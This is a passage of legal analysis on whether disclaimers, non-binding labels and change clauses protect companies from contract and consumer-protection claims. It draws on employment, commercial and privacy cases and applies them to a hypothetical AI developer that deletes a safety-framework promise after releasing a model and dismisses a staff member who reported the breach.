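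Mandatory wording can have a similar effect. Lexplug's *Payne v. Sunnyside Community Hospital* summarises a later Washington appeal in which a hospital had combined an at-will disclaimer with a discipline policy that used phrases like "steps to be followed". The hospital had also told its managers, including Payne, that they had to follow the policy. The appeal court held that this was enough for a trial on whether the hospital had cancelled its disclaimer.

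In *Nelson v. Southland Corp* (Washington Court of Appeals, 1995), the trial court dismissed the employee's claim because Southland's other policies and its conduct did not contradict its disclaimer. The policies clearly restated that employment was at will and said that a supervisor "may" begin the counselling procedure. Southland had also followed the one step it described as mandatory, a vice president's review of the dismissal. An employer that wants its disclaimer to defeat a contract claim therefore has to write its other policies, and train its managers, to be consistent with the disclaimer.

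### The dispute over clear disclaimers

Employers argue that a clear disclaimer should defeat an employee's contract claim. Contract law lets people decline to be legally bound, as section 21 of the Restatement of Contracts recognises, and no law obliges a company to promise job security. A business group supporting the employers in *Toussaint* warned that large companies would be unable to issue policy statements if courts treated each one as part of a contract. The Wyoming dissenters thought the courts kept changing what employers had to do. Justice Cardine wrote in *McDonald* that the majority had only given Mobil more requirements to meet, and asked whether the court would honour a disclaimer that met them or whether the company should scrap its handbook.

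The opposing argument is that a company that publishes a policy to make its staff more loyal, or to keep a union out, has already received the benefit by the time an employee asks it to keep its promise. The New Jersey Supreme Court wrote that it sought "basic honesty" from employers, and thought it unfair to let an employer persuade its workforce that it had made promises and then go back on them.

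That argument does not require courts to reject every disclaimer, and New Jersey's judges did not. Under their rule, an employer may keep its freedom as long as it tells staff plainly that the policy gives them no rights. Staff who understand this are less likely to value the policy. A hidden clause lets the employer avoid that effect, which is a good reason to require disclaimers to be prominent and plainly worded.

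The argument about loyalty is weaker when employees know that a policy is unenforceable but value it anyway, which can be reasonable. Hoffmann-La Roche believed that its manual was not legally binding, yet the court found that the company had almost always followed it. Staff in such a company could feel secure because of its record, even without a right to sue. Courts that let conduct override a disclaimer come close to penalising this reliability, because the more faithfully an employer follows a voluntary policy, the more it appears to be bound by it. The better cases for employees, such as *Swanson*, involve specific assurances from managers as well as a habit of compliance.

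The courts have not settled the dispute. The Michigan Supreme Court (1991) described *Toussaint* as part of a "nationwide experiment" in extending job security to workers without unions. The dispute has also spread beyond handbooks. A New Jersey appeal court (2018) began with the *Woolley* requirements of prominence and clarity when deciding whether a disclaimer in a company's Code was effective. A National Law Review commentary on a New Jersey appeal ruling advised employers to review their codes of conduct as well as their handbooks.

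### The dismissed employee's claim

The employee in the hypothetical case reported a breach of the safety framework on 2 June and lost their job on 20 June. Suppose the developer never deleted its promises, so there is no later change to consider.

The promise not to punish staff who report breaches is definite because it identifies whom the developer will protect, what they have to do and what the developer will refrain from doing. But it is much narrower than the promise in *Toussaint*. The developer may still dismiss the employee for poor work, or for no reason at all, so the employee has to prove that the report was the cause. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a jury may always determine an employer's true reason for a dismissal. A gap of 18 days between report and dismissal would help the employee, although the developer could respond with evidence that it had already planned to cut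 the job.

The developer would also argue that the framework is not a staff document. In *Woolley* the court relied heavily on the fact that few employees had individual contracts, which made the manual the best statement of their terms. An engineer at an AI company has probably signed an offer letter, which may contain an at-will clause. The employee's best reply is that the developer addressed this promise to its staff and could only have meant it to influence what they do. The report would be good evidence that the employee knew about the framework and had continued to work under it.

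If the disclaimer is an ordinary sentence on the last page, New Jersey and Wyoming judges would probably find it inconspicuous, since they rejected similar sentences on the first page. A disclaimer in bold type inside a border would probably be conspicuous enough. The wording "creates no obligations" is plainer than Wakefern's, but employees would not learn from it what could happen to them. New Jersey's rule grew out of promises about job security. If courts applied it to this promise, they might require something like "we may dismiss you for reporting a breach, whatever this document says", which few companies would be willing to print.

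A clause reserving the employer's right to change a policy gives the employer little extra protection while the promise is still in force. In *Toussaint* the majority accepted that staff who know a policy can change have no right to expect it to last, but held that they can expect the employer to apply whatever policy is in force at the time.

The employee would struggle to deny receiving a disclaimer in the same document as the promise. If the developer had circulated its reporting procedure separately, without the last page, Washington law would help the employee more than New Jersey law. The developer's conduct could then decide the case. Training sessions in which managers urged staff to report breaches and assured them they were safe would resemble the meetings in *Swanson*. The sentence on the sales page is weaker evidence, because the developer wrote it for customers and it concerns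 releases rather than staff.

On these facts, the claim would have a good chance of reaching trial in New Jersey, Washington or Wyoming if the clause is in ordinary type. The developer's chances are better in Illinois, where it could cite *Bennett* and argue that nobody could reasonably read a document as an offer when its publisher denies all obligations. A successful employee would normally receive money, and the court in *Woolley* suggested starting with the difference between what the employee would have earned in the old job and what he earned afterwards. Because the developer could lawfully have ended the job later for another reason, the two sides would dispute how many months of pay to count. A whistleblower statute might give the employee a separate claim that does not depend on the framework being a contract.

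The employee cannot use this claim to enforce the promise about threshold X and safeguard Y, because that promise was not a term of anyone's employment. But employees are more likely than the public to have a contract claim when a promise is addressed to staff, as is Anthropic's commitment to protect people who report breaches. If Anthropic dismissed someone for making a report, it would have no express disclaimer to rely on, but it could point to the phrase "voluntary framework". Under the New Jersey test, that phrase would be a poor substitute for a disclaimer because it does not tell employees that the company remains free to punish them.

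## Documents marked non-binding between companies and toward the public

Outside employment, a non-binding clause matters most in documents that two companies have negotiated, because courts expect such documents to be binding. It matters least in policies that a company publishes for everyone. People who sue over those policies usually fail to prove that they had a contract, so the company often wins even without a disclaimer.

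### The presumption that businesses mean what they agree

When commercial parties have made an express agreement, English law presumes that they intended to be legally bound. If they have not, the party claiming a contract must prove that intention, as *Back to first principles*, a summary by the law firm RPC, explains. The presumption therefore applies to a signed supply contract but probably not to a safety framework on a developer's website, since the developer and its readers have not expressly agreed to anything.

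In *Edwards v Skyways* (1964), the phrase "ex gratia" failed to protect an employer that had made an express agreement. LawTeacher's *Edwards v Skyways Ltd* (2021) recounts that the employer, an airline in financial difficulty, was laying off pilots and agreed with their association to pay each departing pilot a sum equal to the company's contributions to the pension fund. The case summary *Edwards v Skyways Ltd* states that the court put the burden of proof on the airline because it had made the promise in a business relationship, not a domestic or social one.

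The two sides had negotiated a definite sum, and a pilot could reasonably take that sum into account when deciding whether to leave. A payment that a company first offers as a favour can become a debt once the company agrees to pay it.

### A statement of policy that was not a promise

The presumption helps only a claimant who can point to a promise. In the 1980s Malaysia Mining Corporation (MMC) wanted the bank Kleinwort Benson to lend to its subsidiary, a metals trader in London. MMC refused to guarantee the loan or accept joint liability for it, and instead gave the bank a letter of comfort, a document in which a parent company reassures a lender about a subsidiary's debts. MMC wrote that it was "our policy to ensure" that the subsidiary could at all times meet its liabilities to the bank. According to LawTeacher's *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysian Mining Corp* (2021), the bank first made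 £5 million available and raised the limit to £10 million after a second, identical letter. The subsidiary defaulted, and the bank sued MMC.

The trial judge drew attention to the presumption about business agreements and decided for the bank, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 1989. isurv's *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation* explains that the court read the letter as a statement of present fact, not a contractual promise about future conduct. MMC had told the bank what its policy was but had not promised to keep it. The presumption could not help the bank, because it concerns whether the parties meant a promise to be enforceable, and MMC had made none.

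In *Kleinwort Benson Ltd v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (MMC), Lord Justice Ralph Gibson said that the court would not disregard the meaning of the words merely because the parties had called the document a comfort letter. But both companies knew that such a letter could offer less than a legal liability to repay, and they had turned to one after MMC refused to give a guarantee.

The bank might still have sued MMC for misrepresentation if the policy stated in its letter had not existed at the time. But the bank had no contract claim if the policy was real and MMC later abandoned it.

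The decision caused a controversy, according to *Reflections on Letters of Comfort* (1991), an article in a Singapore law journal. This is understandable, because a lender wants to know whether the parent will support the debt next year. A statement that holds only for today is of little use for that, and the words "at all times" seem to refer to the future. The best defence of the ruling is that a professional lender asked for a guarantee, was refused, and accepted a weaker document. That defence does not apply well to a published policy, because its readers have usually not negotiated anything.

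The wording also matters. The invented developer's promise about threshold X is plainly about the future, but the sentence on its sales page is closer to MMC's letter.

### How a non-binding term sheet led to $113 million in damages

A term sheet is a short list of proposed terms that companies draw up before they write a full contract. By late 2005 SIGA Technologies, which was developing a smallpox drug called ST-246, was running out of money and approached another drug company, PharmAthene. They negotiated a term sheet for a licence to the drug, with the footer "Non Binding Terms". PharmAthene would pay $6 million in licence fees, up to $10 million more as the drug reached certain milestones, and royalties of 8% to 12% on sales. Justice Seitz (2015), in *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc*, describes what followed:

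1. In March 2006 PharmAthene lent SIGA $3 million. Under the loan contract, if a planned merger between the companies fell through, they had to negotiate a licence in good faith "in accordance with the terms set forth in" the term sheet.
2. In June they signed a merger agreement with a similar clause. They attached the term sheet to both contracts.
3. The drug then did well in trials and SIGA won government funding. Its chief financial officer wrote that it was "a damn shame we had to merge". In October SIGA's board ended the merger agreement.
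4. In November SIGA asked for $40 million to $45 million upfront and half the profits. In December its lawyer wrote that if PharmAthene insisted on the term sheet as binding, they would have "nothing more to talk about". PharmAthene sued about a week later.

Delaware's Court of Chancery found that SIGA had negotiated in bad faith, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld that finding in 2013. The Supreme Court ruled that neither company could in good faith propose terms inconsistent with the term sheet. It also ruled that PharmAthene could recover expectation damages, meaning the profits it would have made under the licence, if the companies would have reached an agreement had SIGA negotiated in good faith.

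The footer did not protect SIGA because the duty to negotiate came from the loan and merger contracts, which were binding and used the term sheet to define what the companies had to negotiate towards. Smith and Watson (2013), in *Agreements to Negotiate in Good Faith May Mean More Than You Think*, note that a preliminary document is often expressly non-binding, while a contractual duty to negotiate from it typically binds. PharmAthene had also argued that the term sheet was itself an enforceable contract, but the Supreme Court did not need to decide that. Like the honour clause in *Rose and Frank*, the footer could not cancel duties that arose under other contracts.

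The damages were based on a forecast of drug sales. PharmAthene's expert first put its loss at $1.07 billion. The trial judge removed sales to foreign governments and later replacement purchases, roughly halved the expected military sales, and moved the first sales from 2008 to 2010. Those and other adjustments reduced the figure to $113 million, which the Supreme Court upheld in December 2015. SIGA put the award at about $195 million with interest up to January 2015, and PharmAthene (2015) estimated $205 million including later interest and other costs.

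A company outside Delaware might have paid much less. According to Morris James' *Supreme Court Upholds Expectation Damages Award For Breach of A Preliminary Agreement*, the dissent pointed out that in such cases other jurisdictions allow only reliance damages, which repay what the claimant spent because it trusted the other side. The evidence of bad faith was also unusually strong. By the time talks collapsed, SIGA's staff had valued the drug at between $3 billion and $5.6 billion, which explained why the company no longer wanted the earlier price.

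### A supplier code that gave workers no claim

The bank and PharmAthene had each dealt directly with the company they sued. Outsiders who rely on a company's policy have a harder task, even when the policy is part of a binding contract. In 1992 Wal-Mart wrote a code, "Standards for Suppliers", covering pay, hours, forced labour, child labour and discrimination, and made it part of its contracts with foreign suppliers. Employees of suppliers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua later sued Wal-Mart. They alleged that it knew suppliers often broke the code, that only 8% of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that its inspectors were pressured to write favourable reports.

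In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009, opinion by Judge Gould), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers California, assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and still upheld the dismissal of the case.

The workers had not signed the supply contracts, so they argued that they were third-party beneficiaries, meaning outsiders whom the parties to a contract intend to be able to enforce it. They relied on a sentence under the heading "Right of Inspection", which stated that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection of production facilities". The court held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had not taken on a duty to do so. A supplier that broke the code could lose its orders, but the contract set out no comparable consequence for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect.

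The workers argued in the alternative that they could enforce the suppliers' promises about working conditions. Those promises were more definite, but the suppliers had made them to Wal-Mart. Even if the workers were entitled to benefit from those promises, they had no contract claim against Wal-Mart, because Wal-Mart had made no promise itself.

"Will undertake" is ordinary language for a promise, and a factory worker could sensibly have read it as a commitment. The court's reading makes more sense from the suppliers' position, since few suppliers would bargain for the burden of inspection. The suppliers' position was the relevant one because a third-party beneficiary gets no greater rights than the party who received the promise.

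The workers' other theories also failed. Wal-Mart was not their employer because it did not control their daily work, and their connection with it was too remote for them to claim its profits. The negligence claim failed because Wal-Mart had never undertaken to protect them. The court said any inspections Wal-Mart carried out were "gratuitous" and so created no duty of care.

An AI developer could cite that last point against a member of the public who argued that its voluntary safety tests amounted to a promise of protection. The comparison is imperfect because the workers complained of mistreatment by other companies, whereas a developer releases its own model.

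### Website policies and the customers who have not read them

Customers deal with a company more directly than its suppliers' workers do, since they pay it, but Northwest Airlines passengers still lost when they sued over its privacy policy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, NASA asked the airline for passenger data for research on airline security. Northwest gave it names, addresses, credit card numbers and itineraries without telling the passengers. The airline had said in its privacy policy that it gave "only the relevant information required by" hotels, car rental agencies and others involved in a booking. Northwest Airlines (2001) had also told users of its booking site that "you are in complete control of your travel planning needs", including the use of their information.

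In June 2004, a federal court in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' contract claim in *In re Northwest Airlines Privacy Litigation*. Samson's *Edwin Dyer, et al. v. Northwest Airlines Corp., et al* reports that the court applied what it called the usual rule, that "general statements of policy are not contractual". *The value of privacy policies*, a news article about the ruling, quotes two more reasons. The word "relevant" in the privacy policy let Northwest decide what to share and with whom. The passengers also had not alleged that they read the policy, so they could not show that they had accepted any offer in it.

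In September 2004, a federal court in North Dakota dismissed a similar case, *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations*. Chief Judge Hovland agreed that broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts and that the passengers had not claimed to have read this one. He added that they had shown no financial loss from the disclosure. The ruling is weaker authority than it looks, because the passengers had not answered the airline's argument about the contract and had already asked to drop their contract claim.

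Neither court needed a disclaimer to reach its decision. A no-obligation clause in Northwest's policy would have been another reason to dismiss claims that failed without one.

Another airline case shows where a non-binding clause might make a difference. JetBlue's policy stated that it would not share customers' personal information with third parties. In 2002 JetBlue and a data company transferred about five million passenger records to a contractor for a study of military base security, and JetBlue's chief executive later acknowledged that this had violated the policy. Judge Amon's 2005 opinion in *In re JetBlue Airways Corp. Privacy Litigation* sets out the passengers' allegations. According to *When Does a Privacy Policy Breach Support a Breach of Contract Claim?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the court assumed that the policy was a valid contract, although customers did not have to open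 it and none claimed to have read it.

A court's assumption is weaker than a ruling on the point, but a company cannot count on every court to follow the Northwest decisions. JetBlue's statement was also firmer than Northwest's. A flat assurance that a company does not share data leaves the company little room for interpretation, so a disclaimer would have to cancel a more definite commitment. AI frameworks that allow a release when the developer finds the remaining risk "acceptable" are closer to Northwest's policy, while the hypothetical promise about threshold X and safeguard Y is closer to JetBlue's.

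The Northwest passengers also did worse than New Jersey employees, who can enforce a manual without having read it. One reason is that a manual sets the terms on which people work every day, while most passengers buy a ticket without thinking about the airline's privacy policy.

### When another contract gives a policy force

A company that is not bound by its policy alone can become bound by signing a contract that requires it to follow the policy. Lawyers call this incorporation. The SIGA and Wal-Mart cases suggest what a claimant should look for in such a contract.

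A policy is enforceable against the company that published it only if it imposes a duty on that company. Wal-Mart's code was part of binding contracts, but it imposed duties on the suppliers rather than on Wal-Mart. Similarly, a customer agreement might require customers to follow the developer's acceptable use rules without requiring the developer to follow its own safety framework.

The contract must also commit the developer to following the policy. A clause stating that "the developer will release models only in accordance with its safety framework" creates a duty and uses the framework to define it, much as SIGA's loan contract used the term sheet. A sentence that only points customers to the framework creates no such duty. Statements like "it is our policy to follow our safety framework" fall in between, and an English court might treat them as it treated MMC's letter.

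Attaching the document, as SIGA and PharmAthene did, makes it easier to prove which text the parties meant. If they link to a web page instead, they could dispute whether they meant the page as it stood when they signed or as the company later rewrote it.

If the framework contains a no-obligation clause, the developer could argue that the customer agreement incorporated that clause too. The SIGA case suggests that this argument is weak, because the term sheet still had its "Non Binding Terms" footer when the companies attached it, and the courts held SIGA to its terms anyway. Even if the framework itself creates no obligations, the customer agreement can create an obligation to follow it. A disclaimer in the customer agreement, such as a statement that the framework is not part of the contract, would protect the developer better. A customer therefore has to read both documents to know whether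 the framework is enforceable.

### The subscriber and the business customer

In the first case, the invented developer's subscription terms do not mention the framework, so a subscriber who sues over the release on 1 June has to rely on the framework itself or on the sales page. Under the Northwest decisions, they would need to show they had read the document before paying. Few of the 40,000 subscribers are likely to have read a safety framework, and those who read to the last page would have found the disclaimer. More will have seen the sales page, which has no disclaimer, but a court could treat its one sentence as a general statement of policy.

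The subscribers would also have to prove a loss. Because they received a working product, they would have to show that it was worth less without safeguard Y. If they showed that people would pay $5 a month less for the product without it, each subscriber's claim for June would be worth $5, and their combined loss would be $200,000. Without such evidence, a court could dismiss the claim as the North Dakota court did, whether or not the framework had a disclaimer.

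The subscribers' position would improve if the subscription terms stated that the developer "will provide the service in accordance with our safety framework". The developer's duty to follow the framework would then be part of the bargain the subscribers accepted. That would give them a good argument against the disclaimer on the framework's last page, though they would still have to prove their loss.

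A business customer has more opportunity to negotiate such a term. Suppose an insurance company pays the developer $30,000 a month under a signed contract. The developer agrees to supply only models that it has released in accordance with its safety framework, and the parties attach the 1 March text. On 1 June the developer breaches the contract by moving the insurer to the new model, which lacks safeguard Y. The disclaimer in the attached framework would probably not protect the developer, for the same reason that the footer did not protect SIGA. The deletion on 10 June does not alter the attached copy.

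The insurer could also calculate its loss. If it stopped using and paying for the model for two months and paid a competitor $45,000 a month for an equivalent service, its extra cost would be $15,000 a month, or $30,000 in total. The insurer would have to show that switching was a reasonable response to the breach.

The result could be different if the contract did not mention the framework and the insurer had only a letter in which the developer stated that "it is our policy not to release models above threshold X without safeguard Y". In an English court the developer would rely on *Kleinwort Benson*. Its argument would be strongest if the insurer had asked for a contractual promise and the developer had refused.

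The insurer's own policyholders would have little chance of enforcing the supply contract in either version. They are in much the same position as the workers in *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, and could enforce it only if the insurer and the developer had intended to give them that right.

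## When a company may rely on its right to change a policy

The invented developer reserved the right, on the last page of its framework, to change the document at any time, and on 10 June it used that right to delete both promises. Whether the deletion helps the developer depends on three questions: did the change clause keep any promise from forming, did the developer have to give notice, and can a change affect what happened before it? The answers can differ, as when California's highest court let a telephone company end a job-security policy but held that the company had to follow the policy until it ended.

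### How a change clause can cost a company its own contract

A policy that the company may change whenever it likes, even for events that have already happened, may be only an illusory promise. A company might welcome that result because nobody can then sue it for breaking the policy, but it becomes a problem when the company wants the other side to keep a promise in return. For example, many US employers require arbitration, under which both sides give up the right to go to court and take their disputes to a private arbitrator. The employer's promise to arbitrate is often what it gives in exchange for the employee's. If the employer can cancel its promise at will, it has given nothing, and the employee is free to sue.

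In November 1997 Halliburton, an oilfield services company, told its employees that it was adopting a binding arbitration programme for all disputes, and that anyone who kept working after 1 January 1998 would be accepting it. James Myers, who had worked for a company in the group for about thirty years, stayed. In 1998 the company demoted him from welding foreman, and he later sued, alleging race and age discrimination. He argued that Halliburton's promise to arbitrate was illusory because the company could amend or end the programme.

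The Texas Supreme Court disagreed in *In re Halliburton Company* (2002, opinion by Chief Justice Phillips), because the programme itself limited Halliburton's power to change or end it. Amendments did not apply to disputes that Halliburton already knew about. The company could end the programme only after ten days' notice, and not for disputes that had already arisen. Myers had to arbitrate because Halliburton could not escape arbitration by changing the rules once a dispute had begun.

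The gym chain 24 Hour Fitness could not enforce its arbitration agreement because its right to change the agreement lacked those limits. John Carey, a sales representative, had signed a form acknowledging the company's "right to revise, delete, and add to the employee handbook", which required arbitration and barred class actions. After he left, Carey brought a class action over unpaid overtime, and the company asked the court to send him to arbitration. In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness, USA, Inc.* (2012), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Texas law and held that the arbitration agreement was illusory.

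The company argued that its change clause did not allow retroactive changes because it did not mention them, but the judges followed earlier decisions that had treated such silence as permission. The company also argued that a change would bind employees only after they had received notice and kept working. The court accepted that both were necessary but held that they were not enough, because even an employer that gave ten days' notice could use that time to cancel arbitration for a claim already in progress.

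The two employers' programmes differed by a couple of sentences, which an employer can easily add. However, the requirement does not apply everywhere. The Fifth Circuit itself noted that notice may be enough under Louisiana law.

Wording that denies any promise can also make an agreement illusory. The Fifth Circuit relied on a 2011 Texas appeal, *Weekley Homes v. Rao*, in which an employer's handbook said its policies were "not to be interpreted as a promise" to handle any situation as the text described. The employer had also agreed to notify staff of changes. The Texas court held that the employer had kept the power to ignore any provision it chose, and that the arbitration clause in the same handbook was illusory. A developer may therefore be unable to enforce a document against its staff if it has told them that the document creates no obligations.

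Employers have had less success when they argue in their defence that their own promises were illusory, as Blue Cross did in *Toussaint*. California judges explained why in a dispute over whether a company could end a policy protecting managers' jobs.

### Ending a promise of job security

In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, promised to retrain and reassign its managers if it eliminated their jobs. It also promised to keep the policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In January 1990 it warned managers that the policy might not last, and in October 1991 it announced that the policy would end on 1 April 1992. Sixty former managers sued. Fifty-two had signed away their claims and lost, leaving eight plaintiffs.

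The California Supreme Court's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) decided for the company by four votes to three. The majority treated the policy as a unilateral contract, in which only the employer makes a promise and employees accept it by working. An employer may end a promise like this if three conditions hold:

1. The policy has been in force for a reasonable time.
2. The employer gives reasonable notice.
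3. The change leaves vested benefits, such as an earned pension, untouched.

The company did not have to offer the managers anything extra for giving up the old policy. The majority reasoned that a continuing job was sufficient consideration, and that if staying at work was enough to accept the original promise, it was also enough to accept the replacement.

The managers argued that a promise the company could end whenever it liked was illusory. The California Supreme Court answered that an unlimited right to change a contract would make it unenforceable, but a right subject to fairness and reasonable notice would not. Pacific Bell had to follow the policy while it lasted, and the promise was "fully enforceable until terminated or modified". The court was more willing than the Fifth Circuit to uphold such a promise. It supplied limits on the company's power to change the policy when the policy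 itself set none.

Chief Justice George, dissenting, objected that Pacific Bell had chosen its own condition for ending the policy and then ignored it. The company had assured managers that the wording about its business plan referred to a serious financial situation and was not meant as an "easy out", but in the lawsuit it chose not to argue that such a situation had arisen. The majority answered that nobody could reasonably measure the condition, so the policy had no fixed duration. This is the least convincing part of the majority's opinion, because Pacific Bell had drafted the condition, and vagueness in a company's own promise is a poor reason for releasing the company from it.

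The federal appeals court that had asked the California judges for the rule applied the majority's answer in its own decision in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*, and held that the company had the right to end the policy as it did. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and the reasons they give for updating their safety frameworks are at least as loose as Pacific Bell's condition. A California court would probably not read those reasons as limiting what the companies may change.

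Arizona had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. ITT, a defence contractor, had promised in its handbooks to lay off hourly workers in reverse order of seniority. In 1989 it added a clause reserving the right to "amend, modify or cancel" the handbook, and the workers signed a receipt for the new edition. On 19 April 1993 ITT used the clause to base layoffs on ability and documented performance instead. Ten days later it laid off three long-serving workers before more junior colleagues, and three more over the next nine months.

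In *Demasse v. ITT Corporation*, the Arizona Supreme Court assumed that the seniority rule had become a term of the workers' contracts. Changing a contract requires an offer, acceptance and consideration, so the 1989 clause was only an offer to change it. The workers had not accepted that offer by continuing to work, since otherwise they could have kept their rights only by quitting. ITT had also given them nothing in return. If continued employment counted as consideration, the court reasoned, an employer could obtain release from a promise by threatening to break it. An employer could also revoke a job-security term and dismiss the worker on the same day, which would make the term worthless from the start.

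The two courts disagree about whether staying at work amounts to consent. *Demasse* also depended on the order of events, because ITT made the promise first and added the change clause later. The Arizona Supreme Court accepted that an employer can disclaim contractual terms in the handbook in force when it hires someone. The Illinois Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Doyle v. Holy Cross Hospital* (1999). *Here's a Disclaimer about Employee Manuals* recounts that the hospital issued a manual in 1971 and added in 1983 that its policies were "subject to change" and were not a contract. The court held that the 1971 manual had already formed a contract, and that the hospital had to give something in return for modifying it. Anyone assessing a non-binding clause therefore needs to know when the company added it.

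Most states follow California, and so does section 2.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement of Employment Law, reproduced in *Employee Handbooks and Policy Statements* (Befort, 2017). Under that section, an employer may "prospectively modify or revoke" a binding policy if it gives reasonable advance notice or makes the new text reasonably accessible to the affected employees. The change then applies to everyone who keeps working after it takes effect. It cannot reduce rights that employees have already earned, or that arise because they reasonably relied on a promise to their detriment.

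The Restatement's drafters justify the rule partly on practical grounds, since a company with a large workforce could hardly negotiate every change with every employee. Befort relays the reply of another law professor, Matthew Finkin, that employers often freeze the pensions of existing staff and hire newcomers on different terms, so they can keep track of two job-security policies as well. Befort also complains that employers have used disclaimers and later changes to make handbooks unenforceable again, and that the Restatement helps them do it.

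### What counts as notice

Even where a company may change a policy on its own, courts disagree about what notice it must give. Befort finds no settled meaning of "reasonable" notice in employment cases. Some courts accept a revised handbook handed out without explanation, while others expect the employer to point out the important changes. In *Asmus* the managers had more than five months' notice. Befort also cites a proposal for notice periods of one week to three months, with the longest for changes that end a promise of job security. Arnow-Richman, in *Modifying At-Will Employment Contracts*, argues that courts should enforce adverse changes to existing employees' terms only if the employer gave reasonable advance notice.

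A company may not be able to hold customers to new terms if it only posts them on its website. Joe Douglas had bought long-distance telephone service from America Online. Talk America took over the business, added charges, an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions, and posted the revised contract online. Douglas said the company never told him about the changes. He paid automatically by credit card, had no reason to visit the site, and used the service for four years before he learned of the charges and sued.

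In *Douglas v. USDC* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that new terms posted on a company's website did not bind Douglas, a customer who did not know about them. A revised contract is only an offer, and a customer cannot accept an offer without knowing that it exists. A party to a contract has no duty to keep checking whether the other side has changed it. To notice a change, Douglas would have had to check the website every day and compare every word with his existing contract.

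The ruling leaves companies some room to argue that posting a change on their website is enough. Ramasastry (2007), who welcomed the decision, pointed out that the court did not discuss what kind of notice would be adequate. The law firm Fenwick (2007) noted that the judges never had the original contract before them, so they could not tell whether Douglas had agreed to notice by website posting. A company whose contract includes such a term could argue that its customers consented in advance. But those customers would still have to check the website daily, which the Ninth Circuit thought unreasonable.

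None of this automatically applies to a safety framework that is not part of a customer's contract. A developer can rewrite such a document without anyone's consent, because doing so does not alter an agreement. Consumer protection law may still restrict how the developer uses the new text.

### Changing the rules after the game

In 2004, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, brought its first case over a material change to a privacy policy. The case was against Gateway Learning, which sold "Hooked on Phonics" reading products. The company had told customers that it did not "sell, rent or loan" their personal information without their explicit consent. Its policy also had a change clause, under which it would notify customers of material changes on its site or by email and let them opt out.

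In April 2003 the company began renting out customers' names, addresses, telephone numbers and purchase histories, along with the age ranges and sex of their children. On 20 June it rewrote the policy to permit sharing with "reputable companies". It did not tell customers about the change, and it kept renting information it had collected under the old policy. It suspended the rentals around 1 July.

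The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004) separated three wrongs:

- **Breaking the old policy.** The company rented out information after telling customers that it would not, which made its statements false or misleading.
- **Applying the new policy to old information.** The FTC called this unfair because it was likely to cause substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed.
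- **Ignoring its own change clause.** The company had undertaken to notify customers of material changes and did not, so that statement was misleading as well.

The first of these charges did not depend on whether Gateway had the right to change its policy. The rentals in April contradicted the text then on the website, and the company could not cure that by posting different text in June. The last charge used Gateway's own change clause against it, because readers can take a company's description of how it will make changes as a factual claim about its practices. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, summarized the agency's position: "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played."

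The case has limited weight as precedent because it ended in a settlement, in which Gateway did not admit breaking the law. The FTC's final order required the company to pay over the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and to get customers' express consent before applying any later material change to information it already held. The order bound only Gateway and its successors. No court tested the theory that retroactive changes are unfair, and the harm was modest. The FTC's analysis of the settlement (2004) refers to unwanted direct mail. The agency has since returned to the subject, warning AI companies in 2024 about quietly changing their terms.

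### The amendment of 10 June

Suppose the developer's two promises were binding despite the no-obligation clause, and the developer deleted them on 10 June without telling anyone. The table shows which text was in force on each date.

| Date | Text in force | Event | What the change clause does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Both promises | The developer publishes the framework | May make the promises illusory if the power to change them has no limits |
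| 1 June | Both promises | It releases the model without safeguard Y | Nothing, because the developer has not yet used it |
| 2 June | Both promises | The employee reports the breach | Nothing, for the same reason |
| 10 June | Neither promise | The developer deletes them without notice | Can permit later releases; may not yet bind staff |
| 20 June | Neither promise | The developer dismisses the employee | Protects the developer only if the deletion bound the employee and covered the earlier report |

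The amendment cannot make the June release compliant, because the promise about safeguard Y was still in the published text when the developer released the model on 1 June. Deleting the promise nine days later changes only what the developer may do from then on. Even under the California rule, which favours companies, they must follow a policy for as long as it is in force, and section 2.06 allows changes only for the future.

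The developer could answer that "at any time" lets it make retroactive changes. The Fifth Circuit read a less sweeping clause in roughly that way, and the promise in that case was therefore illusory from the outset. Applied to the framework, the argument would show that there had been no safety commitment to comply with since 1 March, rather than that the release complied with one. That would be awkward for the developer to tell customers and regulators. The argument would also put at risk any arbitration clause that the developer had put in a staff handbook under the same change clause.

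The developer is in a better position for releases after 10 June. If it releases a second model without safeguard Y in July, it does not breach the amended framework. But a subscriber could still insist on the old rule if their terms require the developer to follow the framework and they never received notice of the change.

The FTC's reasoning in *Gateway Learning* also fits the June release. As with the April 2003 rentals, the company acted against its own published text and rewrote it afterwards. The unfairness charge fits less well, because Gateway still held information that customers had provided under the old policy, while the developer holds nothing comparable from its subscribers except money they had already paid. Both promises were on the website when someone paid $20 on 25 May, but not when someone first subscribed on 25 June.

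The dismissal is harder to judge because it came after the deletion. The developer would argue that a company can break a promise not to punish people only by punishing someone, and that the promise no longer existed by 20 June. *Asmus* gives this argument some support, since the court held that an employer may end a job-security policy and that such a policy creates no vested right.

The employee's simplest reply is that the deletion did not yet bind them. Pacific Bell kept its policy for about six years and gave more than five months' notice before ending it, whereas the developer kept its promise for just over three months and gave no notice. A California court could well conclude that the protection was still in force for staff on 20 June. The developer might respond that a revised page on its website was "reasonably accessible" under section 2.06, but that argument would be weak if the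 developer had first announced the protection to employees by email or in training.

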